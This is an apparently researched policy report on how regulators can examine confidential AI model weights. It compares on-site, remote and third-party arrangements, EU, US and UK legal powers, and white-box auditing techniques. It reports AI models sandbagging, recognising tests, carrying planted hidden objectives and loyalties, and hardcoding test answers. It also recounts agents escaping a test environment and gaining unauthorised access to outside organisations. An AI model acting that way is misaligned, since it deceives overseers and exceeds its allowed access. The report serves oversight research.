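# Three ways a regulator can examine confidential model weights: on-premises review, secure remote access and accredited third parties

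## What is examined, and how the three arrangements differ

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes have to assess a model they do not hold. The company that built it, the developer ("provider" in EU law), runs the model on its own servers and sells access to the answers, but keeps the weights confidential. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A regulator that wants to examine them needs a way to do so without taking a copy or making it easier for someone else to take one. It can send its own staff to the developer's premises, work on the model remotely under technical controls, or rely on an approved outside body.

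The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. When the network gets a training example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt, and developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

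Someone who steals the weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that many safeguards reside in the weights themselves, so anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose developers publish the weights, notes that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it. A stolen copy would be no easier to get back, and if the theft happened during an official examination, the regulator could not undo it by issuing an order.

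### What an examiner may want to see

Most outsiders use a model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. They send text to the developer's servers, which run the model and return text without sending out the weights.

An examiner might also want other quantities that the model computes while producing a reply. Each layer computes intermediate values, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Unlike the weights, activations change with each input. Before producing each word or part of a word, the model also computes a probability for every possible continuation. Examiners usually ask for the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities.

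Training uses a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's output is. For a loss L and a single weight w, the gradient ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training algorithms use gradients to decide how to adjust the weights. An examiner can also use them to search automatically for inputs that make the model misbehave, which is far quicker than guessing them by hand.

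Fine-tuning is further training on additional, usually narrower data. It changes the weights, so the examiner can test the modified model alongside the original.

Training data is separate from the weights, and a developer can open either to inspection while keeping the other closed. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives an example of why access to the data matters. OpenAI's GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams, which looked impressive to anyone unaware that the training data might contain many such drawings. Developers have reasons to withhold the data, because it is expensive to assemble, it may include personal or harmful material, and disclosing it could invite copyright claims.

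### Three levels of access

Specialists sort access into black-box (outputs only), grey-box (some internals, or the ability to fine-tune) and white-box (all internals). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these categories into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to work on it.

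AL1 is black-box access, but broader than a customer's. The examiner can query versions of the model saved at different points in training, read its written chain of reasoning, and switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. AL1 also includes a "helpful-only" variant, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. An examiner can ask both this variant and the ordinary model the same question about a dangerous pathogen, for example, to find out whether the ordinary model is refusing to give information it could provide.

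AL2 adds grey-box tools. The examiner can see log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses, choose the algorithm that picks each next word, and fine-tune the model on data they select. For example, they can fine-tune it on material from a hazardous field to see whether an ability appears that ordinary prompting did not bring out.

At AL3 the examiner has white-box access, so they can see all of the model's activations and gradients and fine-tune it with a custom loss function. For example, they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations to look for signs of sandbagging (scoring below true capability on a test). They also get a detailed breakdown of what the datasets contain, whereas an AL1 examiner learns which topics the developer excluded from the training data.

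None of this requires the developer to hand over the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that an examiner can do white-box work on site, or through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but includes reading, and even rewriting, the weights in AL3. This makes a large difference to security, because an examiner who can read the whole file might leave with a copy of the model and not just the results of a computation. "White-box access" can mean either running computations on the weights or reading them, so an agreement between a regulator and a developer should specify which.

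Access at the deepest level is limited but changing. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. By November, Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators do receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that this tends to happen only where the evaluator has a deep relationship with the developer, for instance as its employee.

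Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the outputs an auditor observes clearly come from the system itself and the same test still works after the developer has changed everything inside it. Cen and Alur accept that such tests can miss some things, including the developer's intentions and whether it followed good practice. They think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary.

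*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar abbreviation for something else. It proposes "AI Assurance Levels", AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Deeper access helps an audit reach a higher grade, but so do staff interviews and internal records.

### Secrets on both sides

The examiner also has confidential material to protect. Its test questions lose their value once the developer has them, because they may end up in the training data of a later model, which can then score well by recall. The leak need not be deliberate. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. For example, a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks may contain material that nobody should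 circulate.

The examiner's methods need protection too. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which certain cars ran software that recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The carmaker could write that software because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would find it easier to game a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and still has the model during the test.

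An ordinary API does not hide the examiner's questions from the developer, since every question reaches the developer's servers in plain text. The developer can promise not to log them, but the examiner has no sure way to check. When the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark faced this choice with OpenAI's o3 model, they ran it on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private set.

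Bucknall and colleagues define the privacy problem in set notation. P_M is the information the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is the information the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E is the information the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M is the information the owner requires from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if either P_M ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty, and a *mutual* privacy problem exists if both are.

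The first overlap clearly includes activations, gradients, training data and sometimes the weights. The second is less obvious. A developer needs assurance that the examiner is keeping within the agreed bounds and handling sensitive material safely. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the examiner work, which also reveals the test questions, even though the developer has no real need to read them.

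Letting the developer watch can help the examination, because the developer knows its model better than anyone and can point out a badly designed test. After the evaluator now called METR tested one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their approach in advance. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access and better documentation. Evaluators may have to rediscover a few things the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think the independence may well be worth that. Their argument is even stronger for a regulator, whose findings may be used against the company offering the help.

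A regulator with legal powers to demand access also has more leverage than outside evaluators, who mostly work under voluntary agreements that a developer can back out of if it dislikes the terms. But Bucknall and colleagues mention that a badly drafted requirement could shift the balance so far toward the regulator that the model's security suffers.

### Place and person

All three arrangements let an examiner test a model without receiving its own unprotected copy of the weights. Giving the examiner a copy would be a simple way to keep the test questions secret, because it could run the model on its own machines, where the developer couldn't see them. Developers have not agreed to this, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights for this purpose.

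In an *on-premises review*, the examiner works at the developer's site on the developer's machines. With *secure remote access*, the examiner works from elsewhere, and technical controls keep the weights from reaching the examiner's location. An *accredited third party* is an outside body, approved against set criteria, that examines the model and reports to the regulator.

A regulator has to choose where the examiner works, either on the company's premises or through secure remote access, and whether the examiner is its own staff or an accredited third party. These choices give four basic combinations, because a third party can also work either way. Brundage and colleagues expect private auditors to work on company premises under controlled conditions or on monitored devices that the company issues.

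| Who examines | At the developer's premises | From elsewhere, under technical controls |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own staff | Inspectors use the developer's machines and report to their own agency | Staff send queries or code from the regulator's offices and receive only permitted results |
| An accredited third party | Approved evaluators work on site, in some cases as embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's, and report to the regulator | Approved evaluators connect from their own offices and report to the regulator |

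A single examination can use more than one cell. For example, an approved body might query the model remotely for weeks, and the regulator's staff might then spend two days on site examining activations that the developer will not send over a network. Individual experts whom a regulator appoints for one case do not fit neatly into any one row, because they act on the regulator's behalf, as its staff do, but come from outside it.

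Writers use the term "third party" differently. Cen and Alur call any auditor "third-party" if the company under audit did not hire it, so a regulator counts as one. In the narrower sense, an accredited third party is neither the developer nor the regulator.

### Four measures

This report compares the arrangements on four measures. The first is depth of access, meaning which of the three levels an examiner can reach in practice. An arrangement that stops at AL1 is inadequate for an examination that needs gradients, even if it is safe and cheap.

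Security has to keep the examiner's questions and methods private, and prevent the developer's weights and training data from getting out through theft, carelessness or slow reconstruction from permitted outputs. Brundage and colleagues ask for test environments that prevent unauthorised disclosure and also stop the company from observing or influencing the tests.

An examination requires both parties to commit money, equipment and the time of scarce specialists. The developer has to spare staff to set up and supervise access, possibly in the weeks before a product launch. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most model evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most.

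The last measure is how much each side must trust the other on matters it cannot check. A developer may have to trust that a visiting inspector will copy nothing, and the inspector may have to trust that the model on the developer's machine is the one the public uses. Technical controls can shift this trust elsewhere. For example, a secure enclave (a processor area that encrypts its memory) shifts much of it to the chip maker. Using a third party requires further trust, because the regulator then depends on the judgement of a body that may also hope for future work from the developer. Improving one measure often worsens another. A developer that records every command an examiner types makes its weights safer, but the examiner must then trust the developer not to read the test questions, unless something conceals them.

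## What regulators may demand under current law

A regulator's legal powers determine which arrangement it can insist on. The European Commission can order a developer to give access to a model's weights and fine it for refusing. The United States and the United Kingdom rely mostly on developers' consent.

### When the Commission may evaluate a model

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.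 Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

The Commission normally starts with paper. Under Article 91 it can require a developer to supply the documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, along with any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. Article 92 covers examination of the model itself. According to the official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds, after consulting a board of member-state representatives:

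- to assess whether the developer is meeting its obligations, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, argues that the Commission should ask for access to a model only as a last resort. That position fits compliance checks, where the Office must first find the documents insufficient. It fits systemic-risk investigations less well, because Article 92 does not set that condition for them.

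The Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards before asking for access. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. The Commission can appoint independent experts to examine the model on its behalf.

### What an access decision can include

The Act mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, does mention them. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it entered into force on 10 August.

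Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission must adopt a decision specifying the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a developer could not comply by offering a connection too slow to test anything. The access may include:

- an API
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define
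- source code, the programs that build and run the model
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the "system state" while interacting with the model.

"System state" has no definition either. A broad reading would cover activations, which an examiner might read or alter while the model generates a reply. The list therefore ranges from black-box access (AL1) to white-box access (AL3).

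Access may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the regulation makes clear that this is not an upper limit. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, objected that the standard would vary between companies. If a developer lets fifty researchers download the weights, the Commission has a clear argument that it should be allowed to do so too. The Commission could still ask to download them if nobody at the company can, but it would not have that precedent. The employee standard probably also covers the helpful-only variants that developers use internally, although the regulation does not list them.

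The Commission may require a developer to disable any logging that could track or record its access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This power addresses the risk that the developer will read the examiner's test questions, but disabling the logs also removes one of the developer's main ways of noticing theft.

Both trade associations that criticised this power wanted the Commission to drop it. CCIA Europe argued that switching off logs conflicts with Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep those models secure, and might also breach data protection or financial rules. BSA (2026), a business software association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that a developer could no longer verify that the Commission had used its access only for the stated purpose. It proposed a logging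 protocol agreed by both sides. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported the power. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argued that a developer watching the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them.

These positions can be reconciled, because Uuk is worried about records of what the examiner asks, while the developers' security depends more on records of who connected and how much data left the premises. The words "to the extent necessary" would allow an order that stops the first kind of logging and keeps the second, but the regulation does not require the Commission to make that distinction.

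### Where the weights must sit

The regulation does not specify where the weights must be during an examination. "Access to model weights" could mean running computations on the developer's servers, reading the file at the developer's offices, or receiving a copy in Brussels. The Commission has to choose among these in each decision, when it specifies the technical means of access.

Some provisions favour leaving the weights in place. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and Article 78 of the Act limits authorities to data that is strictly necessary. If the Commission could get the same result from computations on the developer's machines, it would have trouble justifying taking a copy of the weights. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show compliance with the Act. BSA points out that the code lets them offer outside evaluators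 an API, on-premises testing or secure hardware, and does not require them to provide weights.

Other provisions favour the examiner. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation, and any dispute over the place of examination is likely to depend on how "materially" is interpreted. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers will want to limit what the examiner can run and to check all data leaving the servers. If these controls stop the examiner from extracting activations in useful quantities, the Commission could treat them as a breach.

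The Commission can therefore use all three arrangements, though it has only an indirect legal basis for on-premises review. Neither Article 92 nor Article 2 expressly gives it the right to enter a developer's buildings. It can demand "internal access" or access to the hosting infrastructure, and a developer could provide that access by allowing a visit.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

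The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Comparing the draft with the adopted text shows which objections led to changes.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Adopted text, July 2026 | Requests in the consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to purpose | No necessity test for employee-level access, according to BSA | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | BSA: only what is necessary and proportionate |
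| Weights | On the list | On the list | BSA: remove; Uuk: keep |
| Employee-level access | Included | Included, and expressly not a limit | BSA: remove; Uuk: keep |
| System state | Inspect and modify | Inspect and modify | BSA: inspect only |
| Logging | "Disable and remove" | "Disable" | CCIA Europe and BSA: drop the power; Uuk: keep |
| Real-time data through an API | Commission defines the method | Commission may first invite the developer to propose another | CCIA Europe: drop, or consult the developer |
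| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks |

Industry won more time and some say in how access is given, but lost on what regulators may access. BSA had argued that weights give an examiner far more than a regulatory assessment needs, including the ability to fine-tune the model and repurpose it. It also argued that regulators were contradicting themselves by telling developers to guard their weights closely and then demanding them. Uuk replied in effect that some systemic risks do not show up in tests through an API, and that naming weights in the regulation would avoid long legal battles over what the Act permits.

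An implementing regulation cannot give the Commission powers that the EU AI Act does not contain, as CCIA Europe pointed out when it objected to another article. A developer could argue that weights are what the Act meant examiners to reach through a "technical means" or "tool", and are not such a means or tool themselves. The Commission could answer that the Act's wording is open-ended and already includes source code, which is also a closely guarded secret. The first decision that demands weights may well bring the question before the EU's Court of Justice.

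Uuk also asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity, explicit access to versions without safety training, and published summaries of the findings. The adopted text includes none of these, although the Commission could still grant itself the first two in an individual decision.

### Confidentiality and fines

Article 78 of the Act requires enforcement authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They must also have adequate cybersecurity measures and delete data once they no longer need it. CCIA Europe complained that the draft regulation disregarded these duties, and the adopted version applies them to appointed experts as well. But the regulation sets no technical standard for storing weights, so a developer asked to send a copy would have to judge whether the Commission's "adequate" measures would stop a foreign intelligence service.

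If the Commission finds an infringement and plans a fine, the developer has a right to see the evidence. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the Commission's file without redactions, including documents from other companies, under terms that forbid them to pass anything on. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do more harm than withholding it would do to the defence.

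Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access even if the model turns out to be harmless. But a developer might prefer a fine to the risk of losing its weights, and it is unclear whether the Commission could impose further penalties if the developer kept refusing. Uuk notes that both the Act and the draft refer to periodic penalty payments without specifying when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be.

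In an emergency, the Commission can go further and keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. It must have initial evidence of an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. CCIA Europe also objected to this power, arguing that the Act grants it for AI systems but not for the underlying models.

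### The first cases

By early December 2026 the Commission had used its powers to request information, but no evaluation under Article 92 was publicly known. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began.

The most serious cases concern two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. One of the Office's questions to developers of the most advanced models is whether they run them in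 environments the models cannot escape.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission might open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission does not have to open a formal investigation before it evaluates a model, so it could demand access before or after opening one.

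The cases may also show which models the Commission has authority over. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the two incidents because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, a developer could refuse access to the weights of an unreleased model, which may be its most capable and most dangerous.

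The Commission's evaluation unit also has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that size can make limited use of a legal right to inspect the internals of every leading model, which is one reason the power to appoint outside experts matters.

### The United States

No federal agency has a general power to demand a model's weights. The main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provide for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can ask for weights under such an agreement, but the developer can refuse.

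In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for testing models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to thirty days. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether "access" includes weights. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that participation is voluntary because an executive order cannot create new obligations for companies unless Congress has already granted the power. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

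In practice a developer may find it hard to refuse. De Mooy describes how the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's leading models for nineteen days in 2026, and suspects that developers cooperate because resisting would harm them more. She also mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, as a possible way to force them. These are powers to stop or direct a company's business, and using them to obtain weights would go far beyond the voluntary framework.

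The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor might examine the weights if the company agrees, but the accord gives the government no right to them.

California's SB 53 is binding, but it mainly requires disclosure. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises its duties. The law covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect their weights. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models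 internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. None of these duties gives a state agency access to the model, so California cannot use them to compel or formally request the weights.

SB 53 can still support an outside examination indirectly. A large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework commits the developer to having an outside body test each new model, the state can enforce that commitment. But the developer writes the framework and could avoid the obligation by promising less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires faster incident reporting and a more detailed framework.

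Several proposed bills on advanced AI could change what an agency can demand, but only if Congress passes them. They include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which De Mooy says would require independent audits and security testing.

### The United Kingdom

The UK government tests models through its AI Security Institute, which has no statutory power to demand access. It can request weights or other access, but the developer decides whether to grant it. The institute has still examined leading models before release. In December 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. Uuk cites this test among the evaluations whose evaluators thought more time would have made their work more thorough.

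### When the developer and the weights are abroad

The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and the Commission can address its demands to that representative. But the representative may be a law or compliance firm that does not have the weights.

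The Commission cannot take model weights stored outside the EU by force. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case (1927) that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. EU inspectors could visit an American data centre if the developer invited them, but they could not force their way in or seize a server. The Commission can fine the company and restrict its business in Europe. A developer that valued secrecy more than European customers could leave the market, although the Commission would have five years to fine it for earlier conduct.

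The developer's own government may also object. The United States has already used export controls to shut down a company's models, and a similar order could forbid a developer from sending weights to Brussels. The developer would then have to break one government's rules to satisfy the other's. BSA also argues that compelled access sets a precedent. Once one government has obtained weights, others with weaker security or hostile intentions can demand the same.

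Secure remote access avoids part of this conflict, because the weights do not cross the border. But BSA notes that many models run on other companies' cloud platforms, and that the developer may have no contractual right to give the Commission access to them. It asked the Commission to limit the duty to infrastructure the developer owns or controls, and to approach the hosting company directly for anything else. The adopted text contains neither change, so a developer could face an order it cannot carry out without the cloud company's consent.

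## What access to the weights shows that outputs do not

In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways than direct source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, called the claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite. Much of the later debate about how deep examiners' access should be starts from their paper.

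The main argument for examining the weights is that a language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so an examiner who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs matter. Testing can reveal a failure but cannot rule out others. Such an examiner also cannot study the model separately from its filters. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model for its reasons helps little, because language models' explanations often do not match how they arrived at the answer.

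*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, gives an example. Suppose an examiner finds that threatening a model with deletion makes it answer a request about bombs that it should refuse. The examiner has found a real fault but cannot tell from the output which components failed or how to repair them.

A model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An examiner who sees only outputs can only collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. Access to activations lets the examiner train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, the model probably is not using that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of harmless conversations,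 although the classifier might also fail because it is too simple.

### What examiners do with internals

Casper and colleagues list the common techniques and the access each one needs. Under what they call "de facto white-box" access, an examiner can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. This access supports every white-box technique on their list, so an examiner can do all of the following without a copy of the weights.

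To train a probe, the examiner runs the model on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers h. A linear probe computes a score v·h + b, and the examiner fits v and b so that the two groups get different scores. Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

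A probe can detect information that does not appear in a model's answers. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compares the two on whether 11 open models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. For the smallest Llama 3.2 model, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.873, while the model's answers were right 50.8% of the time. The two measures are not directly comparable, but guessing would score about 0.5 on either. This ability matters to a regulator because a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists it among the main reasons that testing a finished model from outside is insufficient.

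Steering changes a model's activations while it is running. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between a model's activations on contrasting pairs, such as honest and dishonest responses. They then added that difference to the activations at one layer to push later replies towards honesty. The examiner therefore has to be able to change activations as well as read them. BSA's proposal to let the Commission inspect a model's "system state" but not modify it would have ruled out steering.

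Searching for harmful inputs with gradients is simple for images because the gradient shows which way to adjust each pixel. Words cannot change by small amounts, so text algorithms use gradients to propose substitutions and then test them. These algorithms often produce strings that look like nonsense, which a human tester would be unlikely to try. The search can run entirely on the developer's machines and return only the inputs it finds.

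Fine-tuning a model to uncover suppressed abilities can take very little data. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) cites research in which as few as ten examples broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. OpenAI sold fine-tuning of that model through an API, so customers could change the weights without having a copy of them. A regulator's examiner could do the same, but using a custom loss function would require the developer to run the examiner's code.

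| Technique | Operation the examiner needs | What has to reach the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Read activations | Probe scores, or the activations themselves |
| Steering | Change activations during a reply | The altered replies |
| Gradient search | Compute gradients | The inputs found |
| Fine-tuning | Train a modified version on the developer's machines | The modified version's replies |
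| Search for planted behaviour | A mixture of the above, with full control of the prompt | Replies and summaries of internals |

All three arrangements can support these techniques in principle. An examiner at the developer's site can use the developer's own research tools. Remote access works only if the interface offers the operations they require, which an ordinary customer API mostly does not. An enclave can run the same computations in protected memory.

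The volume of data can still be a problem. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each layer computes 8,192 activations for every token (a word or part of a word). Saving all the activations for 3,000 replies of 100 tokens each would take nearly 400 gigabytes, compared with about 140 for the weights. A remote examiner can avoid moving that much data by training the probe on the developer's machines and taking away only its scores.

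### Looking for planted behaviour

Someone could train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances and to conceal this under questioning. To test whether examiners would notice, researchers plant such behaviour in a model and ask others to look for it. In the best-known of these auditing games, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit the scoring system used in training. The teams did not know this objective.

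In an auditing game described by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed had only API access. This supports Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access, but the evidence is thin because only one team was limited to an API. The game also does not show how much the weights helped apart from the training data, since the API team had neither.

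Training data alone can reveal a lot. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. Five black-box techniques never detected it until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and the best technique then succeeded only 17% of the time.

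Lamerton and Roger then had another AI model read samples of 100 training conversations and rate how concerning each one was. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven that received the highest rating were planted. When only about one in thirty was planted, one of the three that received the highest rating was planted. These numbers are small, but finding a single planted conversation would be enough to start an investigation. A more careful attacker might disguise the data. Lamerton and Roger also did not test whether white-box methods would have found the loyalty.

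AuditBench, the largest follow-up to the 2025 game, gives weaker support for white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two training methods to plant each behaviour and two more to stop the model from disclosing it, producing 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

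The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, which made the target continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its reply with chosen words. White-box tools helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against disclosure. Steering towards honesty did especially badly, at 22.3%, because steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent then investigated those faults.

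Part of the problem was the agent conducting the investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained one model to hardcode answers to programming tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can interpret, picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent or a human specialist might have connected those features to the hardcoding. The planted behaviours were also narrow, and may differ from ones that arise by accident in ordinary training.

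The best black-box tools require more access than a customer account gives. The examiner has to control the text the model receives, including the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's, and many commercial APIs do not allow this. A regulator could ask for that control without asking for access to the model's internals.

Fine-tuning did better than any other method at detecting hidden ability, which is a different problem from hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they scored below their true ability unless the prompt contained a hidden password. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes, the team had classified only one model correctly. It concluded that "the only model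 that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbagging models.

Cedar was hard to catch because its makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model's mistakes. Probes indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the makers had added to confuse the testers. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could fine-tune the models, and fine-tuning on a single correct example from a test revealed that Cedar could do much better. In later analysis, the same method restored full performance in both sandbaggers.

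The team still classified only two of the five models correctly in the second phase, partly because it ran out of time and partly because fine-tuning improved some honest models too. This result matters less to a regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model could become, since it needs to measure the model's full ability whether or not anyone has hidden it. But the training example had to come from the same test, because training on other tests did not work. An examiner would therefore need at least one correct answer to a dangerous question. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to restore than ones a model withholds for other reasons.

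### Trading access against queries and computing power

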